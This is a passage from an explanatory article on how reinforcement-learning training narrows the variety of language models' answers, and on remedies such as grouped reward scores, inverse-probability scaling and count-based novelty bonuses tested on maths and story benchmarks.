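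Viswanathan and colleagues also trained models on the grouped scores. In one test, they mixed a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant reward for style. Training on the raw mixture produced a model that favored style at the expense of the instructions, while training on the grouped scores preserved its ability to follow them. In a more realistic test with popular reward models, models trained on grouped scores never did significantly worse on IFEval, GSM8K and MATH than those trained on raw scores, and often did much better. These benchmarks measure quality, so the results only indirectly support the idea that oversensitive scores reduce variety. They show that models learn from differences in score that don't reflect differences in quality.

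### When a user wants the most common answer

Losing variety does the user no harm when a question has one right answer and the model reliably produces it. If the model is uncertain and the user needs a single answer, the most probable answer is also the best guess, preferably given with a confidence level. The most probable answer is a poor choice when it repeats a popular mistake, as on TruthfulQA, or when the user asked for alternatives.

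The effect of training on stories is harder to judge because the same change can help one person and hurt another. A judge model preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, although those stories had lost about 63% of the base model's variety. The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. Think is better for a reader who wants one good story, but it may not be better for an editor who wants sixteen ideas or a website that publishes thousands of stories from the same model.

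When a question involves contested values, a user may get a reasonable answer and have no way to know that everyone else gets the same one. Karouzos and colleagues point out that their measures can't show which points of view disappear when a model's answers become less varied.

### Training that keeps more than one answer

Some remedies put the variety inside a single response. Puri and colleagues, for example, trained models to give fixed-length lists of answers. If each answer comes with a confidence, the user can rank them. If a model puts 50%, 30% and 20% on three diagnoses, a policy that has collapsed to always giving the most likely one is wrong half the time, while a list of all three always includes the right one. The model can give the same list every time and still cover all three. This works for questions with a few distinct answers, but sixteen stories in one response would be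 unwieldy.

Inverse-probability scaling instead changes the update by dividing an answer's reward by the probability that the policy currently gives it. This cancels the advantage that common answers get from being sampled more often. In the earlier example with right answers at 40% and 10%, the rewards become 2.5 and 10.

| Answer | Probability | Logit growth, binary reward | Logit growth, scaled reward |
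|---|---|---|---|
| Commoner right answer | 40% | +0.20 | +0.2 |
| Rarer right answer | 10% | +0.05 | +0.8 |
| Wrong answer | 50% | −0.25 | −1.0 |

The rarer answer now grows four times as fast as the more common one, and the policy settles only when each has a probability of 50%. The scaling also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly accepts an answer that the policy gives once in a thousand attempts, the reward for it is 1,000. Almost every long response is extremely improbable as an exact sequence of words, so a developer would first have to group responses, for example by their final answer.

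Song and colleagues use final answers in this way. They found that the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per mathematics problem on average, even over many samples, so the software can count them. An answer that the model has given *N* times to a problem gets a bonus of 1/√*N*, on top of the reward for being right. The bonus is 1 for the first appearance, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. This is a kind of partial credit, since a wrong answer gets some reward if the model has rarely tried it. Graded rewards can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it.

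The plain bonus helped the models solve more training problems, but it didn't consistently improve their results on new ones. Song and colleagues suspected that it encouraged the models to revisit known wrong answers too often, so they subtracted a constant from it. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer's first three appearances and negative after its fourth. They also removed the bonus whenever every answer in a group was right, because it would have pushed the models away from correct answers.

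A second version penalizes answers that repeat within the latest group of samples, regardless of the model's answers earlier in training. It is meant to keep the finished model's answers varied, while the running count mainly helps the model find solutions during training.

Song and colleagues tested both versions with three random seeds and averaged the results over several sets of competition problems. Both versions beat ordinary GRPO at nearly every number of attempts from 1 to 32. The main exception was the running count with Qwen early in training, which had lower single-attempt accuracy than ordinary GRPO but solved many more problems within 32 attempts. With Llama, ordinary GRPO ended training with worse results than it had at step 100, so the extra variety didn't have to reduce accuracy.
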